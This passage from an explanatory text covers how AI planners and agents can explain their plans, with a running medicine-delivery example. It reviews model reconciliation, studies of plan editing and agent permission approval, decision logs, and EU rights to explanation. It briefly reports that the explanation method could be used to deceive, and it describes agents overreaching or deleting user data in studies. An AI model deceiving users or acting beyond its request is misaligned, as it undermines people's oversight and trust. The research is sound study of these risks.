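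Even when the planner does not undo the change, the comparison can be unfair. In an example from Borgo and colleagues, two trucks deliver two packages. To see whether one truck could do both jobs, the user asks for the first package to go in the truck that already has the second. The planner swaps the packages and still uses both trucks. Replanning only from the moment after the change produces a plan with one truck. In a variant of the problem, however, this plan keeps an earlier step in which the second driver walks for 60 units of time to reach the trucks, although only one driver is now needed. The deliveries finish at time 186, compared with 104 if the software also replans the part before the change.

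Someone who saw only the first figure would think using one truck was much worse than it is. A contrastive answer is fair only if it compares the planner's plan with the best version of the person's idea, and the person usually can't tell how thoroughly the software searched for that version.

### When the person's plan is better

Borgo and colleagues note that planners can't be expected to find the best possible plan for many realistic problems involving times and quantities, so a suggestion from someone who knows the job may improve the plan. If the revised plan is better and passes validation, it makes sense to adopt it.

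Brandão and colleagues simulated such a case. A robot had to reach a shelf, and the planner had 10 seconds to find a path. The researchers, acting as a user, asked why the robot did not go round the left side of the table. The software ran the planner again with more time, found a path close to the suggested one after about 30 seconds, and reported that the original time limit had been too short. From this, a user can learn that the surprising path came from the planner's settings and that a longer search is worth trying.

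Twenty-nine roboticists rated this explanation and three others. The median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for each, compared with a neutral 4 for the way their usual planners account for failures. These ratings do not show that the explanations led to better plans. Some comments were about the planner more than the explanation. One explanation attributed a failure to a poor starting point for the search, and three roboticists said the planner should have tried several starting points anyway.

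### Correcting the mental model

Replanning alone does not correct the dispatcher's mistake about the bridge, so the answer also needs model reconciliation. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati) sets out the conditions formally.

Let M_R be the planning model and M_H the person's mental model of the same task. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π according to model M, and it is infinite if the plan does not work in that model. C\*(M) is the cost of the best plan in M. A plan π that is best in the planning model looks wrong to the person when

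C(π, M_H) > C\*(M_H).

An explanation is a set of corrections E, which changes the mental model to M_H + E. It is complete when

C(π, M_H + E) = C\*(M_H + E),

so that no alternative looks better any more. The minimal explanation is the smallest set E that achieves this. If the person has one particular foil in mind, the requirement is weaker: after the corrections, the plan must work and cost less than that foil.

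Suppose the dispatcher wrongly believes that the bridge is open to the van and that clinic A's loading bay faces the street, when it is at the back. In the dispatcher's mental model, the planner's route takes 85 minutes and the best route takes 35. The software tests sets of corrections, starting with the smallest. The 35-minute route still looks best if only the loading bay is corrected, but correcting only the bridge rules out both routes that use it. Going to A first by the ring road misses B's deadline, so the 85-minute plan is the only one left. The software can stop there and tell the dispatcher only about the bridge.

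Two other kinds of correction are easier to compute. A full correction lists every difference between the models. A plan-only correction lists the differences that concern actions in the plan.

| Correction | What the dispatcher learns | How the plan looks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The bridge is closed, and A's bay is at the back | Best available, with one irrelevant fact |
| Minimal | The bridge is closed | Best available |
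| Plan-only | A's bay is at the back | Workable, but still 50 minutes slower than going over the bridge |

The plan-only correction fails because the van never uses the bridge. It covers unloading at A, which is in the plan, but omits the closed road that explains why the plan has this form. The full correction works here but could overwhelm someone whose beliefs differ from the planning model in a hundred ways. The minimal correction is short but can take a lot of computing, because the software must solve a planning problem for each set of corrections it tests, and *n* differences can be combined in 2ⁿ ways.

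A minimal correction can also stop working when the person learns something else. Suppose a passenger ferry crosses between the clinics in 20 minutes, but the dispatcher doesn't know about it. After learning that the bridge is closed, the dispatcher accepts the plan. A colleague then mentions the ferry, and going to A first looks better again, since the van would apparently reach B at minute 40. Telling the dispatcher at the start that no ferry carries vans, as well as that the bridge is closed, would have prevented this. Researchers call such a correction monotonic, meaning that no remaining difference between the models can overturn it. It is often longer than the minimal one.

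The formal test also assumes that people can work out what follows from a correction. A dispatcher who hears about the bridge must still notice that the ring road makes B late. Chakraborti and colleagues say that their work had not yet modelled people's ability to make such calculations. Because the test concerns only how the plan looks to the person, a false correction could pass it just as well as a true one, so truth has to be a separate requirement. Chakraborti and colleagues note that a planner could use the same method to deceive.

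### Explaining a plan or choosing a more familiar one

Another option is to choose an explicable plan, which is one that people already expect. Such a plan reaches the goal in the planning model and is close to optimal in the person's mental model, even if the planner has a better one. This reduces the need for explanation but may take more time or money. For the van, the workable route closest to what the dispatcher expects goes to A first and then takes the ring road, but it would miss B's deadline, so the planner has to explain its own plan instead.

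*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested corrections and explicable plans with people in a search-and-rescue setting. A robot had an up-to-date map of a damaged building, and its human commander had an old one. Rubble had blocked some paths, and others had opened.

In one study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve had to show that each plan was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimal corrections. So people produce both kinds of explanation without training, although the maps had few differences. Participants were more confident that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written notes, and some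 compared the plan's cost with that of an alternative, which suggests that corrections and contrastive answers work best together.

In the other study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each plan was the best available or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking to see corrections. Most people who asked for corrections judged the plans correctly. They also tended to notice when a plan-only correction did not prove that the plan was best. But every plan could be carried out, so the results do not show whether corrections help people catch a plan that would fail. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret the finding that most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

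People asked for explanations much less often when the plan was explicable, though they still did so about a third of the time. The researchers put this down partly to a scoring system that rewarded caution and partly to the effort of checking a route. Explicable plans were also expensive:

| Plan | Average number of corrections | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
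| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 |

The planner can choose between these by minimising

|E| + α × (C(π, M_R) − C\*(M_R)),

where |E| is the number of corrections and α says how many corrections it is worth making to save one unit of plan cost. With the averages in the table, the three plans score 2.5, 1 + 3α and 10.5α. The robot's best plan wins when α is above 0.5, the compromise wins between about 0.13 and 0.5, and the explicable plan wins below that. A robot with a poor radio link might use a low value, because every message is costly. These thresholds are only illustrative, since the averages come from partly different maps. The formula also counts each correction as equally hard to understand and gives no weight to the effort of checking the plan.

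### When the planner does not know what people believe

The search-and-rescue experiments gave the software both maps. In practice, a planner rarely has a full record of someone's beliefs. One solution is to list the beliefs the person might hold and look for corrections that work in every case. With *k* uncertain beliefs, there are 2ᵏ possible mental models. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a demonstration in which four uncertain beliefs gave 16 possible models, and three corrections justified the robot's plan in all of them. If no set of corrections works for every model, the planner can choose the set most likely to work, given how probable each model is.

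These corrections can include things the person already knows, which is annoying and may reduce trust. The planner can avoid this by first asking what the person knows. If the dispatcher answers yes to "Do you know that the bridge is closed?", the software can rule out half the possible models and may not need to explain anything.

The same method works for several people by treating each person's beliefs as one of the possible models. Suppose the driver knows the bridge is closed but thinks roadworks have closed the ring road. A single message saying the bridge is closed and the ring road is open would justify the plan to both the driver and the dispatcher. Separate explanations might leave them with different pictures of the task, which is a problem for people who have to work together.

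This work dates from 2018 or earlier. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a 2022 book by Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, combines it with research on how planners can learn mental models and how they can explain themselves without a shared vocabulary. According to the book, many modern systems develop internal representations that may not translate directly into human terms. With language-model agents, there may also be no written planning model to compare with the person's beliefs.

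Some researchers instead try to have language-model agents learn what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?*, by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), describes Hedwig, a system that learns when a programming agent should ask software developers for input, based on their decisions and feedback. A system like this could learn that the dispatcher likes to approve route changes, but it would not discover that the dispatcher is wrong about the bridge. Past decisions can also mislead such a system. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents' requests for permission, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

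### What happened when people edited an agent's plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people improve an agent's work when they can change its plan. In the study, 248 people did six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights, with help from an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. Some participants could edit the agent's plan and others could not. Within each of these groups, some could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out in a simulation, while others let it run alone. The agent's original plans were correct for three of the tasks and flawed for the other three.

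Editing did not improve calibrated trust. The researchers asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result, and counted how often the answer matched the plan's quality. The average was about 50% in all four groups. Since half of the original plans were flawed, someone who trusted every original plan would also have scored 50%. Judging by the published averages, people who could not edit trusted correct and flawed plans equally often, about 87% of the time.

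Editing also slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, which the researchers rated from 1 to 5.

| Task | Original plan | Edited, agent then ran alone | Edited, person also supervised the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
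| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

Only the currency plan improved. The original put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it missed a transaction and nobody got the right result. Splitting the step fixed the problem, but only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan got the right result. The original alarm plan was correct, and 89% to 95% of the people who could not edit it got the right result, compared with 75% to 82% of those who could.

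Supervising the agent's actions helped more with one task, the Japan trip, where the plan was correct but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. With supervision, correct results rose from 6% to 23% among people with the original plan, and from 3% to 22% among those who could edit it. An unsuitable itinerary may be easier to recognise than a badly formed step in a plan. Averaged over all six tasks, though, neither editing nor supervision made a reliable difference to how often the result was correct.

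People who edited plans reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and were less confident in the plans. One participant "mostly left the default plans" because they looked fine.

These results suggest that an edit button is not enough for collaboration. The experiment did not compare plans with and without explanations, so it does not show that explanations would have solved the problem. A tutorial covered the rule of one action per step, but the editing screen did not show which action each step would produce. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step so that people can see what an edit would do.

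GPT-3.5-turbo is far behind current models, and a newer agent would probably make fewer of these mistakes. That would not necessarily make editing more useful, because when more of the original plans are correct, an uninformed edit is more likely to damage a correct plan.

### Plan-approval screens

An agent that shows its plan and waits for approval gives people a chance to stop it, but little help in deciding whether they should. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows how much overreach can get through. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third set rules in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending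 money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who wrote rules blocked less overreach than either of the other groups. Their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. In this group, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond the request, and people had personally approved 133 of them. A person's approval is therefore weak evidence that an action was part of the task. Yan compared three complete designs, so the experiment cannot show which feature caused the difference in blocking rates.

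Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. They also want people to be able to reject a single action without rejecting the whole approach, and vice versa. Contrastive replanning already makes a similar distinction between "don't take the bridge on this trip" and "never use the bridge", which can lead to different plans. A plain "reject" button doesn't record which one the user meant, so the planner may propose a slight variation of the same plan.

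A better screen for the van would treat an edit as a question before treating it as an order. If the dispatcher moved A to the top of the list, the screen would keep the original plan and show the consequence:

> If the van goes to A first, it reaches A at minute 20 and B at minute 65, 15 minutes after B's deadline. The faster road, over the bridge, is recorded as closed to this van. Do you want to keep B first or correct the record?

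This combines replanning with a minimal correction, and it also lets the dispatcher correct the planner. If the highways office has just told the dispatcher that the bridge is open to vans again, the planning model needs correcting. Once the dispatcher updates it, the planner can send the van to A first and then over the bridge, which gets the medicine to both clinics within 35 minutes.

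## Accountability to the people a plan affects

Accountability has four parts: someone who must answer, someone entitled to ask, something to answer for, and consequences if the answer is poor. If the van brings medicine late to clinic B, the clinic is entitled to ask why, and the delivery company must answer. If the answer is poor, the clinic can claim money under its contract or find another company.

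Unlike the dispatcher, clinics usually learn about a plan from its effects, so an explanation has to help them judge what other people did, often afterward.

Accountability differs from transparency, responsibility and legal liability. Transparency makes information available without obliging anyone to answer for it. Responsibility means that a task was someone's job or that they helped cause the result. The technician who enters the driving times is responsible for them even if nobody outside the company is allowed to question him. Liability means that the law makes someone pay or bear another penalty, which a court can sometimes impose without hearing any reasons. An AI planner can print reasons, but it cannot pay compensation or lose a contract, so a person or organisation has to be accountable for its plans.

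### The test of strict liability

The accountability argument for explaining plans is that people harmed by a plan are entitled to hold someone to account and need an explanation to do so. The need for an explanation is true by definition, because accountability, as used here, includes giving reasons. A more useful question is whether people need reasons to get what they want from accountability, such as compensation, a changed decision or fewer failures.

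People harmed by a plan may not need an explanation of it to get compensation. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays for it, whether or not they were at fault. Suppose a company's contract gives a clinic €100 for every late delivery. The clinic only has to show the time on the delivery note, and nobody needs to know how the planner works. This is quicker than an inquiry, and the company can't avoid payment with a clever explanation.

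Reasons matter more where a claimant has to prove that someone broke a rule. According to the Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual*, people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, similarly held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit scoring, that people need access to information about how a company uses their personal data in order to exercise other rights, including the right to compensation.

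Payment also doesn't guarantee that the failures stop. If Clinic B's medicine is late 40 times a year, the company pays €4,000 at €100 per delay. It will probably buy better traffic data if the data costs €3,000 a year, but at €6,000 it is cheaper to keep paying. Clinic B would then be paid for each late delivery without learning that the company could have prevented the delays.

If the plan works and the van reaches clinic A within the deadline, the company owes the clinic nothing under strict liability. But the staff may still object to their long wait, and the company can answer that objection only by explaining the reasons for the wait. Similarly, when a hospital refuses a patient a treatment, the patient usually wants the hospital to reconsider, and needs to know its grounds to argue against them. The case for explanation is therefore stronger when people want to contest a decision or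 the priorities behind it than when they only want money.

### Why the van was late at clinic B

Suppose the van leaves at 8:00 with a plan to reach B at 8:40 and A at 9:25. The drive to B takes 55 minutes instead of 40, so the van arrives at 8:55, five minutes after B's deadline. The ring road then takes its usual 45 minutes, and the van reaches A at 9:40, ten minutes late. The van is late at both stops because the planning model used a single travel time for each road, regardless of the hour.

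Four parties had a hand in this:

- **The data supplier** sold the company a table of driving times. For the road to B, it gave 55 minutes for departures between 7:30 and 9:30 and 40 minutes for the rest of the day. The figures were accurate, so the supplier has little to answer for. It would have had more if it had left out the morning figure.
- **The modeller**, who works for a software firm, wrote a "drive" action that accepts one number per road and entered 40. This simplification was defensible, but the modeller should have told the people who use the plans about it.
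- **The dispatcher** approved the plan at 17:30 the day before. The screen showed the van reaching B with 10 minutes to spare and did not mention rush hour. If the dispatcher knew from experience that this road is slow in the morning, the dispatcher also has something to explain.
- **The operator**, which is the delivery company, chose the planner, agreed the deadlines and decided whether anyone would compare planned arrivals with actual ones. If morning vans had been late for weeks, the company had the evidence it needed to correct the model.

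The operator owes clinic B the answer, because the clinic's contract is with the operator. The operator may recover money from the software firm afterwards, but it shouldn't send the clinic to find the modeller.

To learn what difference the mistake made, the company can put 55 minutes into the model and rerun the planner. No plan now meets both deadlines. Going to B first makes B 5 minutes late and A 10 minutes late. Going to A first by the ring road meets A's deadline but makes B 15 minutes late. The total delay is 15 minutes either way, so the company has to choose between missing only one deadline and getting B's medicine there sooner, a choice the modelling mistake had hidden.

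It also hid a better option. A van that left at 7:00 would have reached B at 7:40 and A at 8:25. The company could therefore write to clinic B:

> Your delivery arrived at 8:55, five minutes late. We planned for a 40-minute drive, but at that hour it takes 55. Our data supplier had given us the longer time, and our planning model left it out. Changing the order of the stops would not have got the van to you on time, but leaving at 7:00 would have. From Monday, the morning van will leave at 7:00. You can claim the late-delivery payment.

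"The van was delayed by traffic" would also be true, but it would make the delay sound like bad luck and give the clinic no reason to expect anything to change.

### What a decision record contains

The company can write this letter only if it has kept the right information. The table lists what it needs.

| Item | Entry for the late delivery | What the clinic can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The plan as issued | B first, then the ring road; B at 8:40, A at 9:25 | What the company intended |
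| Version of the model and data | Model with one time per road; depot to B 40 minutes; bridge closed | Which assumption was wrong |
| Alternatives considered | Two routes need the closed bridge; one reaches B at minute 65 | Whether a better plan was available |
| Goals and weights, and who set them | B within 50 minutes and A within 90, set by the operations manager | Who put B before A |
| Approvals and changes | Dispatcher approved at 17:30 without changes; copy of the screen | Who could have stopped the plan, and what they knew |
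| What was then done | Left 8:00, reached B 8:55 and A 9:40 by the planned roads | Whether the fault lay in the plan or in carrying it out |
| What would have changed the outcome | Leaving at 7:00; no change in the order of stops | What the company should do differently |

The company can work out the last item afterwards, but only if it has kept the others. It needs the model and data exactly as they were when the planner ran. If someone corrects the driving time the next morning and overwrites the old file, a later investigator will see 55 minutes in the model and may conclude that the dispatcher ignored that figure.

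The company needs to record who set the goals and weights, because clinic A's complaint is really about the deadlines. The company has a good answer if the operations manager set the deadlines after asking both clinics how urgently they needed the medicine, but not if the manager copied them from an old contract.

With a classical planner, the company can use the stored model to show why each alternative to the plan fails, even if the search never fully examined it. A language-model agent may have written only one plan. If it lists alternatives a week later, the list can show whether the plan was good, but it is not evidence that the agent considered them when planning. The agent may also produce a different plan if given the same request again, so the company has to store the original plan, the documents the agent read and the results its tools returned.

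### Logs of what agents did

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 software developers who work with programming agents. Only 41 of them (20%) reported logging or auditing the agent's actions. Controls applied before the agent acts were much more common, with 63% requiring approval or a warning before risky actions and 53% restricting what the agent could access. These controls may prevent harm, but without a log it is hard to establish afterwards what the agent did.

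The developers were volunteers who described their own habits, and the researchers did not try to recruit a representative sample. The 20% figure also combines keeping logs with inspecting them. More developers may have a record, because some agent software may save a history that they never open. But programmers are more used to logs than most people, so dispatchers or clinic managers are probably no more likely to keep and inspect them.

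An agent's actions can have effects that its finished work does not show. An agent might delete a file or read a password while writing good code. Someone who reviews only the code will not notice, just as a clinic that receives its medicine on time will not notice that the delivery van broke the speed limit.

A log can also be too long to use. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan et al., 2026) tested whether language models can find the decisions in an agent's record that a person should check. One test used 100 real programming sessions. In the sessions that contained such a decision, the agent had made a choice the user later objected to, such as deleting saved data while cleaning up after a session. The models saw only the record from before the objection.

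The eight models' average score for identifying the decision was about 0.42 when they read the original record. Sun and colleagues then organised the record into a graph that linked each request to the agent's actions and responses, with pointers to the original text. The average rose to about 0.47, and seven of the eight models improved. The best score was still only 0.52, so a company that stores everything and expects a model to find the important decision later is taking a risk.

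It is safer to mark important choices when someone makes them. In the delivery example, the choice that caused the harm was a single number in a model file. A complete log would include that number among thousands of other entries, but an investigator would have found it right away from a note reading "morning driving times left out".

### What EU data protection law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and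 contest the decision. Under Article 15, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and about the decisions' significance and likely consequences.

The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court had already ruled that Dun & Bradstreet owed her an explanation, but there was no agreement on what it had to contain. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna wanted the firm to disclose the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the result.

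The Court recognised a genuine right to an explanation. It reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it, so the right to information has to be good enough to support the right to contest. This is the argument from accountability in legal form. The Court then decided what would satisfy it:

- The firm must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result.
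- The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the firm used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must also understand how the firm used them.
- A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- The complexity of the system does not excuse the firm from explaining it.
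- In a case like CK's, it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The last point describes a contrastive explanation. CK might learn that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for two more years. The rejection of a step-by-step description matters for plans because the agent's log is the easiest thing for a company to hand over. A court or regulator may need that log, but the person affected needs a short account drawn from it. The phrase "actually applied" also appears to rule out an attractive explanation that had nothing to do with the result, although checking this is a separate and difficult problem.

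The GDPR would not help clinic B, because it protects people and their personal data, while the clinic is an organisation and the plan concerns roads and deadlines. The van's driver might have a claim if the company's software allocated shifts by scoring each driver's past performance and a low score significantly reduced the driver's pay.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its heaviest requirements to "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires that such a system can automatically record events while it operates. Article 13 requires its maker to supply instructions that let the organisation using it interpret its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system disregard its output, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These articles provide some of the information needed for a decision record,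 but they do not give an affected person the right to see that record.

*Article 86*, as set out by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives such a right. A person can ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. For the van, the deployer would be the delivery company, not the software firm. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

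Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a deployer cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the output. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc concludes that Article 86 matters only when the GDPR gives the person no explanation. Article 86 does not define "clear and meaningful". BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must let people effectively challenge the decision. This is close to the purpose the Court found in the GDPR.

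The main limit on Article 86 is its scope, which excludes most plans. It covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those under point 2, which concerns critical infrastructure.

| Setting | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Deciding who is eligible for public healthcare; sorting emergency patients by urgency | Planning a patient's treatment |
| Driving | Nothing specific to driving | Self-driving cars; safety systems for managing road traffic |
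| Logistics | Allocating tasks to workers by their behaviour or personal traits; setting priorities for ambulances | Ordinary delivery routes |
| Finance | Scoring a person's credit; setting a person's price for life or health insurance | Investment plans; detecting fraud |

Small differences in use can determine whether the healthcare entry covers a system. The AI Act Service Desk's examples for that entry class a system as high-risk if it decides who is eligible for preventive screening. A system that only identifies people in need of preventive care is outside the entry, unless someone uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. A treatment planner may still be high-risk as a medical device, but devices come under a different annex, which Article 86 does not cover. Road-traffic safety systems are in Annex III, as INNOQ's unofficial summary, *Annex III*, notes, but Article 86 excludes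 them because they fall under point 2.

The start date of the right to an explanation is less clear than its scope. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, together with Articles 12 to 14, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. For high-risk systems that are products or parts of products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amended timetable, which Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 113*, does not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk does not apply yet.

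The amended Article 111, which Eduverse reprints in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, also supports the later date. It applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin only if their design changes significantly after that. On the most natural reading, then, Article 86 gives nobody an enforceable right before 2 December 2027. A lender that installs a credit-scoring system in March 2027 and never redesigns it might never have to give explanations under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes. Until Article 86 applies, people who want an explanation will mostly have to rely on the GDPR or a contract.

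The Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include death, serious harm to health and the infringement of fundamental rights (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act). Reporting matters because people can't demand reasons for a failure they never hear about. For example, a patient may never learn that a planner moved them down a list, whereas Clinic B can see that its van is late.

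### One decision or many steps

Both laws refer to "a decision", which suits a single choice such as refusing someone a phone contract. A plan contains many choices and may change while someone carries it out. Suppose a hospital's planner postpones a patient's appointment by a week, four times in a row, as more urgent cases arrive. A one-week delay might not affect the patient significantly enough for either law to apply, but a four-week delay could. If each change counts as a separate decision, the hospital may never owe the patient an explanation.

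*How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the Court of Justice held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to accept or refuse a customer. An early step can therefore count as the decision even when a different organisation takes the final one. By analogy, a patient might treat the first plan as the decision if the staff then followed it with little thought. But the SCHUFA case concerned one score and one refusal, so a court might not extend it to a plan that the staff revised four times.

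A plan's sequence of steps also makes it harder to say what would have changed the outcome. With a credit score, the firm can change one fact and recalculate the score. If the company changes the van's departure time, the later arrivals change too, so it has to run the planner again, which is practical when it has kept the planning model. But if an agent spent a week exchanging emails with suppliers, nobody knows how they would have replied to a different first message, so a confident answer would be partly guesswork.

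The fact that decides a person's case may also be about someone else. The Court suggested telling people how different personal data would have changed the result, but the patient's appointment moved because other patients were more urgent, so changing the patient's own data might have made no difference. A useful explanation would have to describe the rule for ranking patients and who adopted it, so the patient would again need the goals and weights in the decision record.

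One workable approach is to treat the original plan and each revision as decisions, and to assess their combined effect on the person. The hospital would then explain the four postponements together. Neither law clearly requires this, but a hospital that keeps a record of each revision could do it with little extra work.

### Blaming the person who approved the plan

Explanations can make accountability worse if they direct blame to the wrong person. When a delivery is late, for example, the record might contain only the line "approved by the dispatcher at 17:30". That line is short and easy to understand, and it suits both the software firm and the delivery company. But without the reasons behind the driving times, the record would make the dispatcher look like the cause of the delay.

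An approval by itself probably doesn't mean much. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. For six of the seven types of action, developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. In Yan's experiment on permission rules, people had personally approved most of the actions that went beyond their requests.

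Some of these people were careless, but their working conditions matter too. A dispatcher who must approve 120 plans in an eight-hour shift has four minutes for each, and an employer that sets that workload shares the blame for what the dispatcher misses.

An approver should answer for a fault only if they could reasonably have noticed it and had the power to act. The dispatcher could have chosen an earlier departure, but nothing on the screen showed that one was necessary. Unless the dispatcher knew about the morning traffic from experience, the modeller and the operator are responsible. The record should therefore include what the approver saw, how long they had and what they could change.

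This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the operator usually keeps the record and writes the explanation, and can leave out the copy of the screen or the length of the shift. The dispatcher needs the right to see the record and add to it, and a clinic or regulator should be suspicious of an explanation that names only the most junior person involved.

### Trade secrets and other people's information

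Companies also object that an explanation could reveal trade secrets. Dun & Bradstreet argued that it did not have to tell CK more than it already had because of a trade secret. The Court of Justice rejected a general exemption. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the competent authority or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The Court also found that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

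The conflict between explanation and secrecy is often smaller than companies suggest, because a good explanation rarely has to reveal secret information. Clinic B needs only two driving times, 40 and 55 minutes, not the supplier's whole table or the planner's source code. The Court's view that a formula would not be an adequate explanation also supports this.

Protecting other people's information is harder when explaining plans, because a plan often serves several people at once. To tell clinic A why it came last, the company has to mention that someone else had a more urgent deadline. If clinic B needed the medicine for a particular patient, the full reason could reveal that patient's condition. The company could tell clinic A that another delivery had to arrive within 50 minutes for medical reasons and let a regulator inspect the details.

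Inspection by a regulator or court protects the secret, but the affected person has to rely on someone else's judgement, and the process can take years. In CK's dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month, the Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the Court of Justice did not explain what that ruling required until February 2025.

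## Uncertainty about whether a plan will work

Clinic B learned from the company's letter that the drive had taken 55 minutes instead of 40. It would have helped the dispatcher to know the evening before that the drive might take that long. Someone who knows how a plan might fail can choose a safer one, prepare a fallback or watch for early signs of trouble.

Uncertainty is a reason to explain a plan, but it also limits how much assurance an explanation can give. A planner calculates a plan's chance of success from its planning model, so the figure leaves out any risk missing from the model.

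### Four kinds of uncertainty

| What is uncertain | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| How actions turn out | The drive to B usually takes 40 minutes but sometimes takes 55 | Spare time or a fallback |
| The state of the world | The bridge may have reopened this morning | A call to the highways office |
| Whether the planning model is right | The model may leave out rush hour | Comparing planned arrivals with actual ones |
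| What the user believes | The dispatcher may think the bridge is open | Asking, or a correction that works for every likely belief |

Planners often handle uncertain outcomes with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that gives, for each action in each state, the probability of every possible next state and a reward, which is negative if the action is penalized. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) also describes a version for when the state of the world is uncertain and the planner gets only partial information about it, called an observation. For example, a radio report of "delays near the river" is an observation that makes it more likely, but not certain, that a bridge is closed.

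Errors in the model are harder to deal with, because the planner uses the same model to calculate the risk. If the modeller enters 40 minutes as the only possible driving time to B, the planner will put the chance of success at 100%.

*When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026) describes a related mistake, in which language-model planners are more confident that a plan is feasible than their partial information justifies. For example, an agent might find an old notice that the bridge is open to vans and plan a route over it. Even if every software tool then worked correctly, the van would have to turn back at the barrier.

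An explanation should distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to missing information, because they call for different responses. "80% confident" could mean that the road to B is slow one morning in five, or that the planner lacks information about whether the bridge is open. A phone call would help find out whether the bridge is open, but it would not help predict the traffic.

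### When a courier is worth €60

Suppose the drive to B takes 55 minutes with probability 0.2 and 40 minutes otherwise. On a slow morning, a van carrying both parcels misses both deadlines, as it did when clinic B's delivery was late. This costs the company €500 in compensation and wasted appointments. The company could instead send B's parcel by courier for €60 and send the van straight to A, which would cut the chance of a missed deadline to 0.02. For simplicity, any failure costs the full €500.

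The expected cost of each plan, leaving out the van's running costs, is:

- **Van alone:** 0.2 × €500 = €100
- **With the courier:** €60 + 0.02 × €500 = €70

The courier is cheaper by €30 on average, although on most mornings the van alone would have been enough. If a failure costs *L* euros, the courier is cheaper on average when *L* is above about 333, because 60 + 0.02*L* is then less than 0.2*L*.

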